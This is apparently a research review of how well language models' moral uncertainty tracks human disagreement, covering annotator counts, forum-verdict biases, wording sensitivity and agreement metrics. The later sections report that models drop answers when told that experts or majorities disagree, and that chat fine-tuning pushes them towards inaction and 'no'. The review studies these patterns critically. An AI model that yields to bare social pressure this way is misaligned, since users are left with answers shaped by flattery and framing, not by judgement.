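Three annotators are too few to show whether a single dilemma is contested. All three will agree 25% of the time on a question that splits people 50/50, and 37% of the time on one that splits them 70/30.

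The Moral Dilemma Dataset, from *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, does much better, with about 32 verdicts per dilemma. But the standard error at an even split is still 0.09, and the researchers sorted the dilemmas into consensus bands only 0.1 wide. A dilemma that truly splits people 50/50 would land above the lowest band (0.5 to 0.6) about 22% of the time. One on which 65% of people agree would land in the correct band only 42% of the time.

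These errors can also make the gap between a model and people seem to grow as people disagree more, which is the pattern critics look for. Suppose that every dilemma in a set truly splits people 70/30 and that a model always gives the majority verdict. The true gap is then 0.30 on every dilemma. With 32 verdicts each, some dilemmas will look evenly split by chance and others close to unanimous. Because the same 32 verdicts determine both a dilemma's agreement band and its gap, the average gap would be over 0.4 in the lowest band and under 0.2 where 80% to 90% of people seemed to agree. Researchers could avoid this by using half of the verdicts to choose the band and the other half to measure the gap.

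Halving the standard error takes four times as many people. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger sample of 54,827 verdicts on 135 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum as the Moral Dilemma Dataset.

| Source of human answers | What people judged | Answers per dilemma | Standard error at an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
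| MoralChoice, clear half | Whether one action is clearly better | 3 | 0.29 |
| MoralChoice, ambiguous half | Which rules each action breaks | No verdicts | None |
| Sauter and Schirmer's survey | Which action to take | About 33 | 0.09 |
| Moral Dilemma Dataset | Whether the behaviour was acceptable | About 32 | 0.09 |
| Chen and colleagues' dilemmas | Who was at fault | About 406 on average, at least 50 | 0.025 on average, at most 0.07 |

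### What forum verdicts leave out

A larger sample reduces chance error but can't correct for how the verdicts were collected. The Moral Dilemma Dataset began with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and 684,360 direct replies. GPT-4o mini rewrote the posts in case models had memorised the forum. The same model was then asked three times whether each rewritten post seemed to come from the forum, and the dataset includes only the 7.2% of posts that the model never recognised.

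This protects against memorisation, but it means that commenters judged the original post while models judged the rewritten one. If the rewriting left out a detail that had divided the commenters, or made one party sound more reasonable, the human split no longer describes the text that the models saw. The filter may also favour certain kinds of dilemma, because it keeps only posts that are hard for a model to recognise. Those posts may divide people more or less than the forum's usual ones.

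The mix of easy and contested dilemmas probably doesn't match the forum's. The 1,618 dilemmas are split as evenly as possible among five equally wide bands (324, 324, 324, 323 and 323), which would be very unlikely without deliberate balancing. Chen and colleagues report that they also chose their mix. They picked 105 dilemmas in which 30% to 50% of verdicts were in the minority, and 30 in which the minority was smaller. An average over either set therefore depends on how many contested dilemmas the researchers included.

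Forum users can blame the poster, the other party, everyone or no one, or they can ask for more information. Having five possible verdicts makes a yes/no split harder to define. The Moral Dilemma Dataset keeps only the verdicts that blame the poster alone or the other party alone. Chen and colleagues drop only requests for information. They count "everyone is at fault" as a verdict against the poster and "no one is at fault" as one in the poster's favour.

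In an invented dilemma, 12 verdicts blame the other party, 10 blame the poster, 8 blame no one and 2 blame everyone. The consensus level is 12/22, or 0.55, under the first rule and 20/32, or 0.63, under the second, which is in the next band up. The difference is probably small for most posts, because the Moral Dilemma Dataset dropped only 1.4% of verdicts. But the dropped verdicts include those of people who thought both sides had a point, a view that a yes/no split can't record. People who asked for more information were declining to judge, which is a form of indecision.

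The forum's verdicts are also not independent, because commenters can read earlier replies before writing their own. Chen and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,159 people to test how much other people's verdicts matter. Participants judged two dilemmas, saw how forum users had judged them, and then judged them again. A control group labelled each dilemma's topic instead of seeing any verdicts. Participants changed their verdict or lost confidence in 5.3% of judgments in the control group and in 15.9% after seeing how the forum had split. The rate was 27.3% for those who learned that they were in the minority and 7.9% for those in the majority.

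If commenters react in the same way, the forum's verdicts will be more lopsided than the opinions its users would have formed alone. The experiment doesn't establish how much more, because it showed people a summary of the split, whereas commenters see individual replies in a ranked order. It also counted losses of confidence together with changes of verdict. Commenters also choose which posts to answer, and someone who disagrees with the first twenty replies may leave without commenting. Chen and colleagues counted comments instead of votes partly because votes pile up behind the leading verdict. The Moral Dilemma Dataset also counts comments, so it avoids the worst of this problem.

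### Contested questions and careless answers

Two people can give different answers because they disagree, or because one of them misread the question or clicked without thinking. Only disagreement should make a model uncertain. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask the same people another question about the same dilemmas, one with a fairly clear answer.

Data from *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) make this comparison possible. The paper studies whether models treat people differently according to race and gender. Three people each labeled 100 items adapted from DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday moral problems. In one item, a teacher sees a close friend and colleague bullying students, and must either stay silent or report it. The annotators chose an option after reading the dilemma, and chose again after reading a bad consequence of each option. They also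 said which option was better for the person described, regardless of whether it was right. In the teacher item, that person was the bullying friend, and the answer was to stay silent.

Pairs of annotators agreed 66% of the time on what to do, 68% after reading the consequences, and 96% on which option was better for the person described. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects such figures for chance:

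κ = (A − E)/(1 − E),

where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. With two options chosen about equally often, E is 0.5. Agreement of 66% then gives (0.66 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.32, and the other two figures give 0.36 and 0.92.

Carelessness can't explain the low scores. Suppose attentive annotators always agree on who benefits, and the 4% disagreement on that question comes entirely from random answers. Each annotator would then be answering at random on about 4% of the items, and removing that noise would raise agreement on what to do from 66% to about 67%. The remaining disagreement must come from the question itself, because the annotators either had different moral views or found the choice hard and could have gone either way.

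The annotators' agreement doesn't show which dilemmas were contested, though. We would expect about 67% agreement if every dilemma split people 79/21, but also if two thirds of the dilemmas split people evenly and everyone agreed on the rest. A model that was unsure about every dilemma would suit the first set, but in the second it would be wrong to be unsure about the third of the dilemmas on which everyone agreed.

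Chen and colleagues' experiment helps to show whether people on opposite sides of a dilemma hold firm views or are themselves torn. Participants rated their confidence on a four-point scale from "uncertain" to "certain". They chose "certain" in 2,394 of the 4,318 first judgments, or 55%, even though most of the dilemmas had divided the forum fairly evenly. In the control group, few people changed their verdict or lost confidence when asked again. This suggests that the splits come more from firm disagreement between people than from indecision within each person. The evidence is only partial because participants gave their second answer within minutes and would have remembered the first. The other 45% of judgments came with some doubt, so a split on one of these dilemmas mixes disagreement with indecision.

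### When a method treats disagreement as error

Researchers who label large amounts of text usually want one label per item, so they must combine conflicting answers. MoralChoice used a majority vote. A more refined method gives more weight to annotators it estimates to be more reliable. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) used this method on more than 250,000 annotations by nearly 700 people. The annotators marked whether a tweet, news passage or Reddit comment expressed concerns such as care, fairness or loyalty, rather than judging dilemmas.

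The method, a variant of the Dawid–Skene model, assumes that each text has one true label. For each annotator, it estimates how often that person gives each answer when a particular label is true. The probability that label k is the true one for a text is then

Pr(true label = k) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …,

where π(k) is how common label k is overall, y₁ is the first annotator's answer, and θ₁(k, y₁) is the probability that this annotator would give that answer if k were true. Nobody knows the true labels in advance, so the method estimates them together with the annotators' reliability. People who usually agree with the rest come out as reliable.

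Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, one annotator is right 95% of the time, and two others are right 60% of the time. If the reliable annotator answers "yes" and the other two answer "no", the score for "yes" is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 and the score for "no" is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability of "yes" is therefore 89%, although most annotators said "no". This is sensible if the other two were careless.

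The method gives much stranger results for a question that divides people. Suppose 100 people judge the dying mother's request, 55 would refuse and 45 would assist, and the method rates each person as 80% reliable, which is the average reliability that Skorski and Landowska's model assumes before it is fitted to any data. Each person's answer multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4 in favour of their side. The 45 who would assist cancel out 45 of those who would refuse, and the remaining ten make the odds that "refuse" is the true label 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. The method turns a near-even split into near-certainty because it estimates which single answer is correct rather than how many people hold each view.

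If the annotators disagreed on everything, the method would give them lower reliability scores and its labels would be less certain. If everyone's estimated accuracy were 55%, the odds in the same example would be only about 7 to 1. The problem is worst in a set that mixes easy and contested dilemmas, because annotators get high reliability scores by agreeing on the easy ones and the method then uses those scores to settle the contested ones. The method also penalises anyone with a consistent minority view. A person who opposes assisted dying on religious grounds, in a group that mostly supports it, would look unreliable on every dilemma about death. If their estimated accuracy fell below 50%, the method would count each of their answers as evidence for the opposite answer.

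Skorski and Landowska say their method captures human disagreement, but their model represents it only as annotators' error rates. They report that people missed a moral concern 52.7% of the time when it was present according to the estimated true labels, compared with 19.4% for language models. Some of these misses are probably real oversights, since an independent expert sided with the models on most of a selected group of disputed posts. Others may be reasonable disagreement about what a text expresses.

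Agreement also varied with who the annotators were. Pairs of crowd workers labelling news passages for a single moral concern agreed about 66% to 72% of the time, while a small team of trained annotators labelling tweets agreed 76% to 86% of the time. The texts differed, so training may explain only part of this gap. Training is useful when the task has rules, as with deciding whether a tweet appeals to loyalty, but training annotators to agree about assisted dying would remove the disagreement the scenario sets are meant to measure.

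Researchers can screen out careless participants without assuming that a dilemma has one correct answer. Chen and colleagues used three attention checks and required participants to pass at least two. Of the 2,171 people who finished the study, 2,159 met that requirement. The Moral Dilemma Dataset has no such check on its commenters, but it preserves the split in their opinions by keeping all of their yes/no verdicts instead of reducing them to a single label.

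### Whose disagreement counts

Even a perfectly measured split in opinion describes only the people who answered. About 90% of MoralChoice's annotators lived in the United States and the rest in other English-speaking countries. Three quarters were between 25 and 44. The "clear" scenarios are therefore those that seemed clear to a mostly American group, largely in that age range. Most respondents to Sauter and Schirmer's survey were young and had a European cultural background.

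The Reddit data come from a different but similarly narrow group. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* acknowledges that the forum over-represents people who are online, expressive and comfortable discussing their lives in public. Chen and colleagues used English-language posts and mostly English-speaking participants, a few of whom complained that Reddit was an unrepresentative source of opinion. Their verdict counts are the most precise of those compared here, but they can't show how people divide over assisted dying because the study left out rare topics and potentially distressing ones, including death, race and sex.

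A consensus level can depend heavily on which population is surveyed. Suppose that 90% of people in one country think a grown son must give up his job to care for his father, and that 10% of people in another country of the same size think so. A survey in either country would find a consensus level of 0.9, but with opposite majorities, and a survey of both together would find 0.5. A model that always answered yes would match most people in the first country and contradict most people in the second. Compared with the pooled answers, its answers would seem not to reflect an even split.

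The data sets here can't show how often this happens. The Moral Dilemma Dataset's researchers estimated commenters' age, gender and political leaning from the other forums the commenters used, but did not estimate their country. Chen and colleagues did record nationality, and including it improved their predictions of whose judgments would weaken, so people from different countries may also differ in how readily they give way to a majority. MoralChoice would be easy to check, because researchers could put its 687 clear scenarios to annotators in countries where English is not the main language and see which ones still won a majority. Until then, a model's doubt about one of those scenarios could be a mistake or could reflect a disagreement that the original annotators had no way to reveal.

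## Whether the uncertainty survives a change of wording

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked GPT-4o a thousand times whether to pull the lever. It answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, and most of the other replies discussed the difficulty without giving a clear answer. The clear answers split 57/43, an entropy of 0.98 bits, as one would expect from a model that is unsure about a hard question.

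All thousand requests used the same wording, though, so the repetitions reduce the chance error in the 41.5% to under two percentage points for that wording only. If GPT-4o would mostly answer no when "no" is listed first, the 57/43 split comes from the layout of the question. People don't disagree about trolleys because of the order of the options, so such a split would carry no information about human disagreement. Firm answers need the same check. OpenAI's o1-mini answered yes to the same request 99.2% of the time, and that figure also holds for only one wording.

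MoralChoice measures a model's uncertainty within a single wording (QF-E) separately from how much its answers differ between wordings (QF-C), but many studies use only one layout. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined the methods behind some earlier results and found that how the options were presented had biased those results. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. Kwon and colleagues' confidence scores for the self-driving car dilemmas came from replies that began with "Case", so those scores may partly reflect that label.

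### Retelling the same quarrel

The most detailed test of rewording is *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each Reddit story in 11 ways, and the four models they tested judged every version, choosing among the forum's five possible verdicts. The rewrites fell into three families:

- Surface edits removed a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence.
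- Point-of-view edits retold the story without the forum's jargon, in the first person or as the story of "the main person".
- Persuasion edits added a sentence that cast the narrator in a better or worse light, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and agreed that all kept the core conflict. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the model's most common verdict across three runs on the original story.

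| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion | Three runs on the original not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

The researchers treat the last column as the noise floor, the rate of change expected without any rewording, and conclude that surface edits mostly fall within it. This floor is too high because three runs fail to agree more often than a single new run differs from their majority verdict. Suppose a model gives its favourite verdict with probability 0.9 and one other verdict the rest of the time. Three runs will fail to agree 27% of the time, but a new run will differ from the majority verdict only about 12% of the time. With two possible verdicts,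 the floor should be between one third and two thirds of the figures in the last column, or roughly 3% to 6% on average. Surface edits therefore probably cause a few flips beyond the noise.

The point-of-view result is much larger but harder to interpret. When the researchers retold a story, they also replaced the forum's labels with new ones such as "At_Fault" and changed the instructions to match. The 24.3% therefore combines the effects of the retelling and the new labels, and Oh and Demberg found that labels alone can change answers.

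A separate experiment on 100 of the original stories varied the instructions. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, which developers use to set a model's behaviour, changed 22.5%. Removing them, so that the model saw only the story, changed 55.0%. The researchers conclude that such choices matter more than any change to the story, but the two sets of rates aren't comparable. The 100 stories included equal numbers for each of four verdicts, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party, which is the most stable verdict. The smaller sample therefore contained a larger share of easily changed cases.

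The 55.0% also includes sorting errors, because a second model had to turn free-form advice into one of the five verdicts. Two people who did the same sorting agreed on only about two thirds of the replies. Even so, 21.0% of the replies without instructions gave no verdict, and the share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. How decisive the same model appears therefore depends heavily on which format a researcher uses.

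Longer reasoning made the verdicts only slightly more stable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured layouts in 67.8% of cases without extended reasoning and 69.2% with it. The figure was 61.3% for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and 58.6% for V3, the model R1 is built on.

### Where the flips fell

It would be most useful to know whether flips concentrate on stories that divide people, but the researchers did not measure this. They had four models' verdicts on each story but did not calculate how the forum's commenters had split.

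A model's own entropy on a story did correlate with its flip rate, but fairly loosely, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. The abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71, but the lower figures come from a safer analysis that kept the reference verdict separate from the runs used to measure entropy. By these figures, entropy accounts for about a quarter of the variation in flip rates for DeepSeek and about a twentieth for GPT-4.1.

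Flips were also most common where a model had first blamed no one. In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models initially blamed nobody. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him, although his actions were the same.

The paper gives the flip rate for such verdicts as 30.2% in one passage and 54.0% in another, so the true rate is unclear. The second figure comes from a set of rates that is inconsistent with the overall flip rate of 12.4%. If 55.6% of verdicts blame the other party and flip 8.9% of the time, and the rest flip at least 29.8% of the time, the overall rate must be at least 18%. Only the ranking of verdict types by flip rate is reliable. Stories in which nobody seems at fault may well divide people, but people could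 also agree almost unanimously that no one is to blame.

Three models that write out their reasoning before answering sometimes re-checked their first conclusion. Stories that led to re-checking under all three layouts got the same verdict across layouts 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% for stories that never did. The researchers attribute the re-checking to ambiguity in the story, because when one model re-checked on a story, the others did so 85.2% of the time. That overlap would be meaningful if 45.8% of all the reasoning texts contained re-checking, as the main text reports, but no more than chance would produce if 85.6% did, as an appendix reports.

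### Contradictions in free prose

Fixed lists of verdicts can hide or create contradictions, so it helps to look at what models write without a list. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested three open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They asked each model to reason within one ethical theory at a time: deontology, which judges actions by rules; utilitarianism, by their outcomes; or virtue ethics, by the character they express. This removes one innocent explanation for contradictions, that the model switched theories between questions.

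Nokhiz and colleagues wrote three versions of the question for each scenario and theory. Human annotators and software agents built on Gemini translated the answers into modal logic, a formal language that can express that an action is obligatory, permissible or forbidden. Two answers contradict each other if, for example, one makes telling the truth obligatory and the other makes it forbidden in the same situation. Each set of three answers gives three pairs to compare, and the share of contradictory pairs ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario.

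The 78% is the worst case. The three versions of each question differed slightly in the moral tension they raised as well as in style, so some of the contradictions may be reasonable answers to different questions. The translation into logic can also introduce errors. The work has no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether people would contradict themselves less across the three versions, or whether contradictions are more common on scenarios that divide people.

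### Irrelevant text before the question

Sauter and Schirmer's variations added facts that could matter morally, such as lives saved. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, added text that should not matter. They took 30 short personal stories from a psychological database, ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant, and put one before each moral question. An unpleasant story might describe a foul smell, and a pleasant one a picnic. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, because these could excuse someone from their usual duties.

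On the MoralChoice scenarios, Shaw and colleagues measured how likely a model was to follow the moral rule:

P = p(follow) / (p(follow) + p(break)),

where the two probabilities come from the model's scores for the two answers, averaged over both orders of the options. They tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models with three to four billion parameters each.

| Test | Model with the largest shift | Effect of unpleasant text, compared with no added text | Compared with neutral text |
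|---|---|---|---|
| MoralChoice, clear half | Llama 3.2 3B | Rule-following down by over 30 points | Down by a little over 10 points at most in any model |
| 500 short questions ("Is this wrong?") | Qwen3 4B | "It's wrong" up by over 20 points | Up by over 15 points |
| 250 Reddit disputes | Gemma 3 4B | "Everyone is at fault" up by 7.1 points | Up by 4.5 points |

The drop of more than 30 points exaggerates the effect of unpleasantness, because all three kinds of story, including the pleasant ones, made Llama less likely to follow the rule. Around 20 of those points probably came from having any extra text in front of the question. The irrelevant stories averaged 941 characters, while the short "Is this wrong?" questions averaged 57. Effects were less predictable on the Reddit disputes, which averaged 2,158 characters. GPT-4.1 was much steadier than the small models, and its shifts on the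 short questions and the Reddit disputes were not statistically significant.

For the comparison with human disagreement, the important detail is that the largest shift occurred on the clear half of MoralChoice. Annotators had agreed that one action was plainly better in those scenarios, so a model can be very sensitive to irrelevant text where people are not divided. For Gemma and GPT-4.1, unpleasant text significantly reduced rule-following on the clear scenarios but not on the ambiguous ones, relative to no added text. If sensitivity were a sign of difficulty, we would expect the opposite. (A result can reach significance in one set and miss it in another even when the two effects are about the same size, so this is only weak evidence.)

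### "No" and doing nothing

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* explains a set of experiments from University College London with the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Someone who answers no when asked whether they would leave the call to help should answer yes when asked whether they would stay on it. According to the article, models often answer no to both questions.

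Those experiments appear in Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. In the first, a representative sample of 285 Americans and several models answered 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more strongly than people. Psychologists call this preference for inaction omission bias.

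The second experiment, with 474 people, replicated the omission bias and found that most of the models, unlike the people, also leaned towards the word "no", so reversing the question could reverse their decision. 404 Media puts this bias at 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 in the four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5). An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes GPT-4o as an exception. A third experiment, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

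A bias towards answering "no" distorts any measure of uncertainty that relies on one wording. Suppose a model would leave the call 60% of the time if the wording had no effect, and that the bias adds 15 percentage points to the "no" answer. The model then answers "yes" 45% of the time when asked whether it would leave, and "no" 75% of the time when asked whether it would stay. The first wording gives an entropy of 0.99 bits and makes staying look slightly more likely, while the second gives 0.81 bits and a clear majority for leaving. Averaging the two rates of leaving recovers the 60%.

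Averaging over wordings doesn't remove omission bias, because doing nothing remains the same choice however the question is phrased. In MoralChoice, refusing the dying mother's request is both the rule-following answer and the passive one. GPT-4, PaLM 2 and the two Claude models gave that answer across six layouts. Their consistency doesn't show whether they weighed her request or simply preferred not to act.

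Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this fine-tuning is the likely source of both biases. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the biases appeared in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but not in the pretrained one. This fits the view that training shapes a model's apparent moral uncertainty, here through a habit that isn't tied to any particular subject.

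### Pressure from experts and majorities

Chatbot users also push back. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, measured how often nine models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama and Qwen, changed their answers under pressure. They used 2,000 moral items from ETHICS and 1,000 factual questions, each with two options. After recording a model's first answer, they asked again with a note claiming, without giving reasons, that leading experts or a near-unanimous majority favoured one option.

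Some notes pushed towards the answer that the benchmark labels as correct, and others pushed away from it. With the strongest notes, the models gave way at these average rates:

| Questions | Abandoned an answer that matched the label | Abandoned an answer that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 31.8% | 40.2% |
| Moral | 37.1% | 36.8% |
| Moral, where at least seven of the nine models had agreed | 34.3% | 31.7% |

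On factual questions, models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. On moral questions, they yielded to pressure about equally in both directions, even where most of them had started with the same answer. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models can't distinguish good moral pressure from bad.

The labels make that conclusion doubtful. Before any pressure, the models matched the moral labels 50.3% of the time, which is about chance, and GPT-4o matched them 48.6% of the time. The three leading models in Machidon and colleagues' study matched the human majority far more often on a different selection of ETHICS items. The conversion to two options may have broken the link between the labels and what the models were judging. If the labels are unrelated to the models' answers, the "right" and "wrong" first answers are two random halves of the same set, and models will abandon both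 at about the same rate regardless of their moral sense.

The items on which the models agreed support the same conclusion. The published counts imply that at least seven of the nine models gave the same first answer on 1,349 of the 2,000 moral items, compared with about 360 if each had tossed a coin. Yet those shared answers matched the labels only 51% of the time. The models had something in common that the labels didn't capture, which could be a moral view or a habit, such as preferring one option letter or the more disapproving answer.

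The evidence that models give way easily is stronger. An unsupported note changed about a third of the moral answers, even on the items where most models had agreed, though Kim and Flanigan did not measure agreement among people. The rate ranged from about 10% for Llama 3.1 70B to 68% for GPT-4o mini. It also depended heavily on the instructions. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning first raised the average to about 51% in both directions, and telling the model to judge independently cut it to 16% or 17%. The moral items were the same in all three conditions, so their difficulty can't explain these changes.

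### Whether fragility can be a sign of difficulty

Framing sways people too. Yeung's meta-analysis of 21 samples, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, found that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, by about 0.8 standard deviations. With a difference that large, roughly 79% of judgments of the action would be harsher than the average judgment of the inaction. Shaw and colleagues cite older experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful, though critics dispute whether such experiments are valid. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people were more likely to waver once they learned they were in the minority.

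A defender of the favourable reading can go further and argue that a model should be easier to sway on hard questions. If a change of wording shifts the gap between the scores of two answers by an amount b, the odds between them change by a factor of e^b, or 2.72 when b is 1. A change of that size moves a model from 50/50 to 73/27, but only from 90/10 to 77/23 and from 99/1 to 97/3. So if models are close to an even split on the questions that divide people, rewording will shift their answers most on those questions, and this fragility will be a sign of difficulty.

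The argument shows only that fragility should follow the model's own uncertainty, as *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* found. Whether fragility also follows human disagreement depends on why the model was nearly evenly split. A small model that doesn't understand the instructions may be split 50/50 on whether to run over a pedestrian, and a trivial edit will change its answer.

Kim and Flanigan's results don't fit even the first step. On factual questions, models gave way to misleading notes less often when they were more confident. The rate fell from 57.7% when the probability of a model's first answer was below 0.5 to 19.3% when it was above 0.9. On moral questions, the rate rose from 19.6% to 41.2% between the same two groups. These figures pool seven models, so they could reflect differences between models. If the models that gave way most easily also tended to assign high probabilities,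 the pooled rate would rise with confidence even if each model gave way more often when it was unsure.

The reply about framing also affects the human side of the comparison. If people's answers depend on the wording, a split among people measured with one wording is partly a result of that wording. A fair comparison would average people's answers over the same wordings as the model's.

The defender's claim has a testable consequence. Sensitivity to wording must rise with measured human disagreement, even among questions of the same length and on the same topic. For each dilemma i, a researcher could fit

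sensitivity(i) = a + b × disagreement(i) + c × length(i) + topic(i) + error(i),

where sensitivity is the share of rewordings that change the model's verdict, minus the share of plain repetitions that do, and disagreement is the entropy of people's answers. The rewordings must leave the moral facts alone, so they could include a new option order but not a note about what the neighbours think. If b is clearly above zero, fragility carries information about human disagreement. If b is close to zero, fragility is a fault in the model or in the test.

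The comparison needs to hold length fixed because contested dilemmas can take longer to describe, as they do in MoralChoice, and Shaw and colleagues' results suggest that irrelevant text affects longer questions less. Topic matters because a model trained to be careful about a subject such as abortion might react to small changes in phrasing whether or not people disagree about the particular question.

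None of these studies ran this test, and the closest evidence conflicts. Scherrer and colleagues found that models were about equally inconsistent on clear and ambiguous scenarios, which suggests that b is near zero. Li and colleagues found greater sensitivity on challenging questions, which suggests that b is further from zero.

Most of the data for a proper test already exist. Chen and colleagues' 135 dilemmas are enough to detect a correlation of 0.24 about four times in five, although the set has few clear cases, which would make a real relationship harder to see. The 2,939 stories in the fragility study offer a much wider range. Four models have already judged 11 rewrites of each story, and the commenters' verdicts on the original posts are public.

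## Whether a model and people are unsure about the same questions

A language model can be as uncertain as the public on average but uncertain about different questions. Boundary mass, the share of scenarios that are close to an even split, measures only the *level* of uncertainty, because it doesn't depend on which scenarios are close. Measuring the *match*, or whether a model is unsure about the same questions that divide people, requires both human and model answers to each question.

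Only match would make a model's wavering useful as a sign that people disagree.

### Same average, different questions

Six invented questions show the difference. Each cell gives the split of answers and, in brackets, its entropy in bits.

| Invented question | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down for a pedestrian? | 98/2 (0.14) | 99/1 (0.08) | 75/25 (0.81) |
| Return a lost wallet? | 92/8 (0.40) | 95/5 (0.29) | 50/50 (1.00) |
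| Keep a promise to help a friend move? | 85/15 (0.61) | 85/15 (0.61) | 85/15 (0.61) |
| Report a friend who cheats? | 75/25 (0.81) | 75/25 (0.81) | 60/40 (0.97) |
| Tell a dying father a comforting lie? | 65/35 (0.93) | 60/40 (0.97) | 95/5 (0.29) |
| Help a dying parent end her life? | 52/48 (1.00) | 50/50 (1.00) | 99/1 (0.08) |
| Mean entropy | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Both models are almost exactly as uncertain as people on average. The mean gap compares them with people question by question:

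mean gap = average over questions of |entropy of the model − entropy of people|.

It is 0.04 bits for Model A and 0.50 bits for Model B. Spearman's rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps and compares only the order of the questions, from least to most uncertain:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of questions and d is the difference between a question's rank for the model and its rank for people. Identical orders give 1 and exactly reversed orders give −1. Model A orders the questions as people do, so ρ is 1. For Model B the differences are 3, 4, 0, 1, 3 and 5, their squares add up to 60, and ρ is 1 − 360/210 = −0.71.

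The mean gap and the rank correlation can also favor different models. Suppose a third model answers 84/16 on every question. A fourth orders the questions correctly but is much too firm, with splits from 99.9/0.1 on the pedestrian to 90/10 on the dying parent.

| Invented model | Mean entropy | Mean gap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, unsure where people are | 0.63 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
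| Model B, unsure elsewhere | 0.63 | 0.50 | −0.71 |
| The same 84/16 split every time | 0.63 | 0.27 | Undefined |
| Too firm, but in the right order | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The model with one fixed split has a smaller mean gap than the firm model, although only the firm model's doubts would help anyone tell a contested question from a settled one. If we square the gaps before averaging them, the result divides exactly into three parts:

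mean squared gap = (difference in averages)² + (difference in spreads)² + 2 × (model's spread) × (people's spread) × (1 − r).

Here a spread is the standard deviation of entropy across the questions, and r is the ordinary correlation between the model's entropies and people's. The last part is the penalty for being unsure about different questions than people are, and it is zero for a model that is equally unsure about every question. Researchers who report only an average gap can therefore shrink it by making the model more unsure about every question by the same amount.

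Entropy also doesn't depend on which answer is more likely. If Model A chose to accelerate at the pedestrian 99% of the time, its entropy on that question would still be 0.08. A test of whether a model matches people has to compare their verdicts as well.

### What a fair test needs

The test starts with a measured human split for each question. Those splits contain chance error, so even a model that reproduced the true splits would not correlate perfectly with the measured ones. Researchers can estimate the limit from the human answers alone. They divide the respondents to each question into two random halves, work out the consensus level in each half, and correlate the two sets of levels across questions. If that correlation is r, the standard correction for using half-sized samples (the Spearman–Brown formula) gives the reliability of the full sample:

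R = 2r / (1 + r).

The highest correlation that a perfect model could expect is then √R.

The Moral Dilemma Dataset can be used to estimate this limit. Its measured consensus levels are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, so their variance is 1/48. With 32 verdicts per dilemma, chance error contributes about 1/192, a quarter of that variance. R is therefore about 0.75, and the two halves should correlate at about 0.60. A perfect model would score about 0.87, so a model that scored 0.43 would be halfway to the best possible result. The calculation is rough near an even split, where chance error can change which side has the majority.

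The number of questions matters too. With 20 questions, a true correlation of 0.4 could easily appear as anything from about −0.05 to 0.72.

Researchers should measure the model's uncertainty with QF-E, the average entropy within a wording, and show people the same wordings. They should exclude refusals from the entropy and report their share separately. They can then check whether the model also refuses more often on the questions that divide people, which would be another kind of match.

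A model's entropy can correlate strongly with people's just because both vary by topic. Suppose that people's entropy averages 0.9 on questions about death and 0.5 on questions about work, that a model's averages 0.8 and 0.4, and that within each topic the two vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. With equal numbers of questions on each topic, the overall correlation is 0.8, although the model's entropy doesn't indicate which questions about death are contested. A model trained to be careful about death would produce this result. Comparing questions of similar length within a topic avoids the problem.

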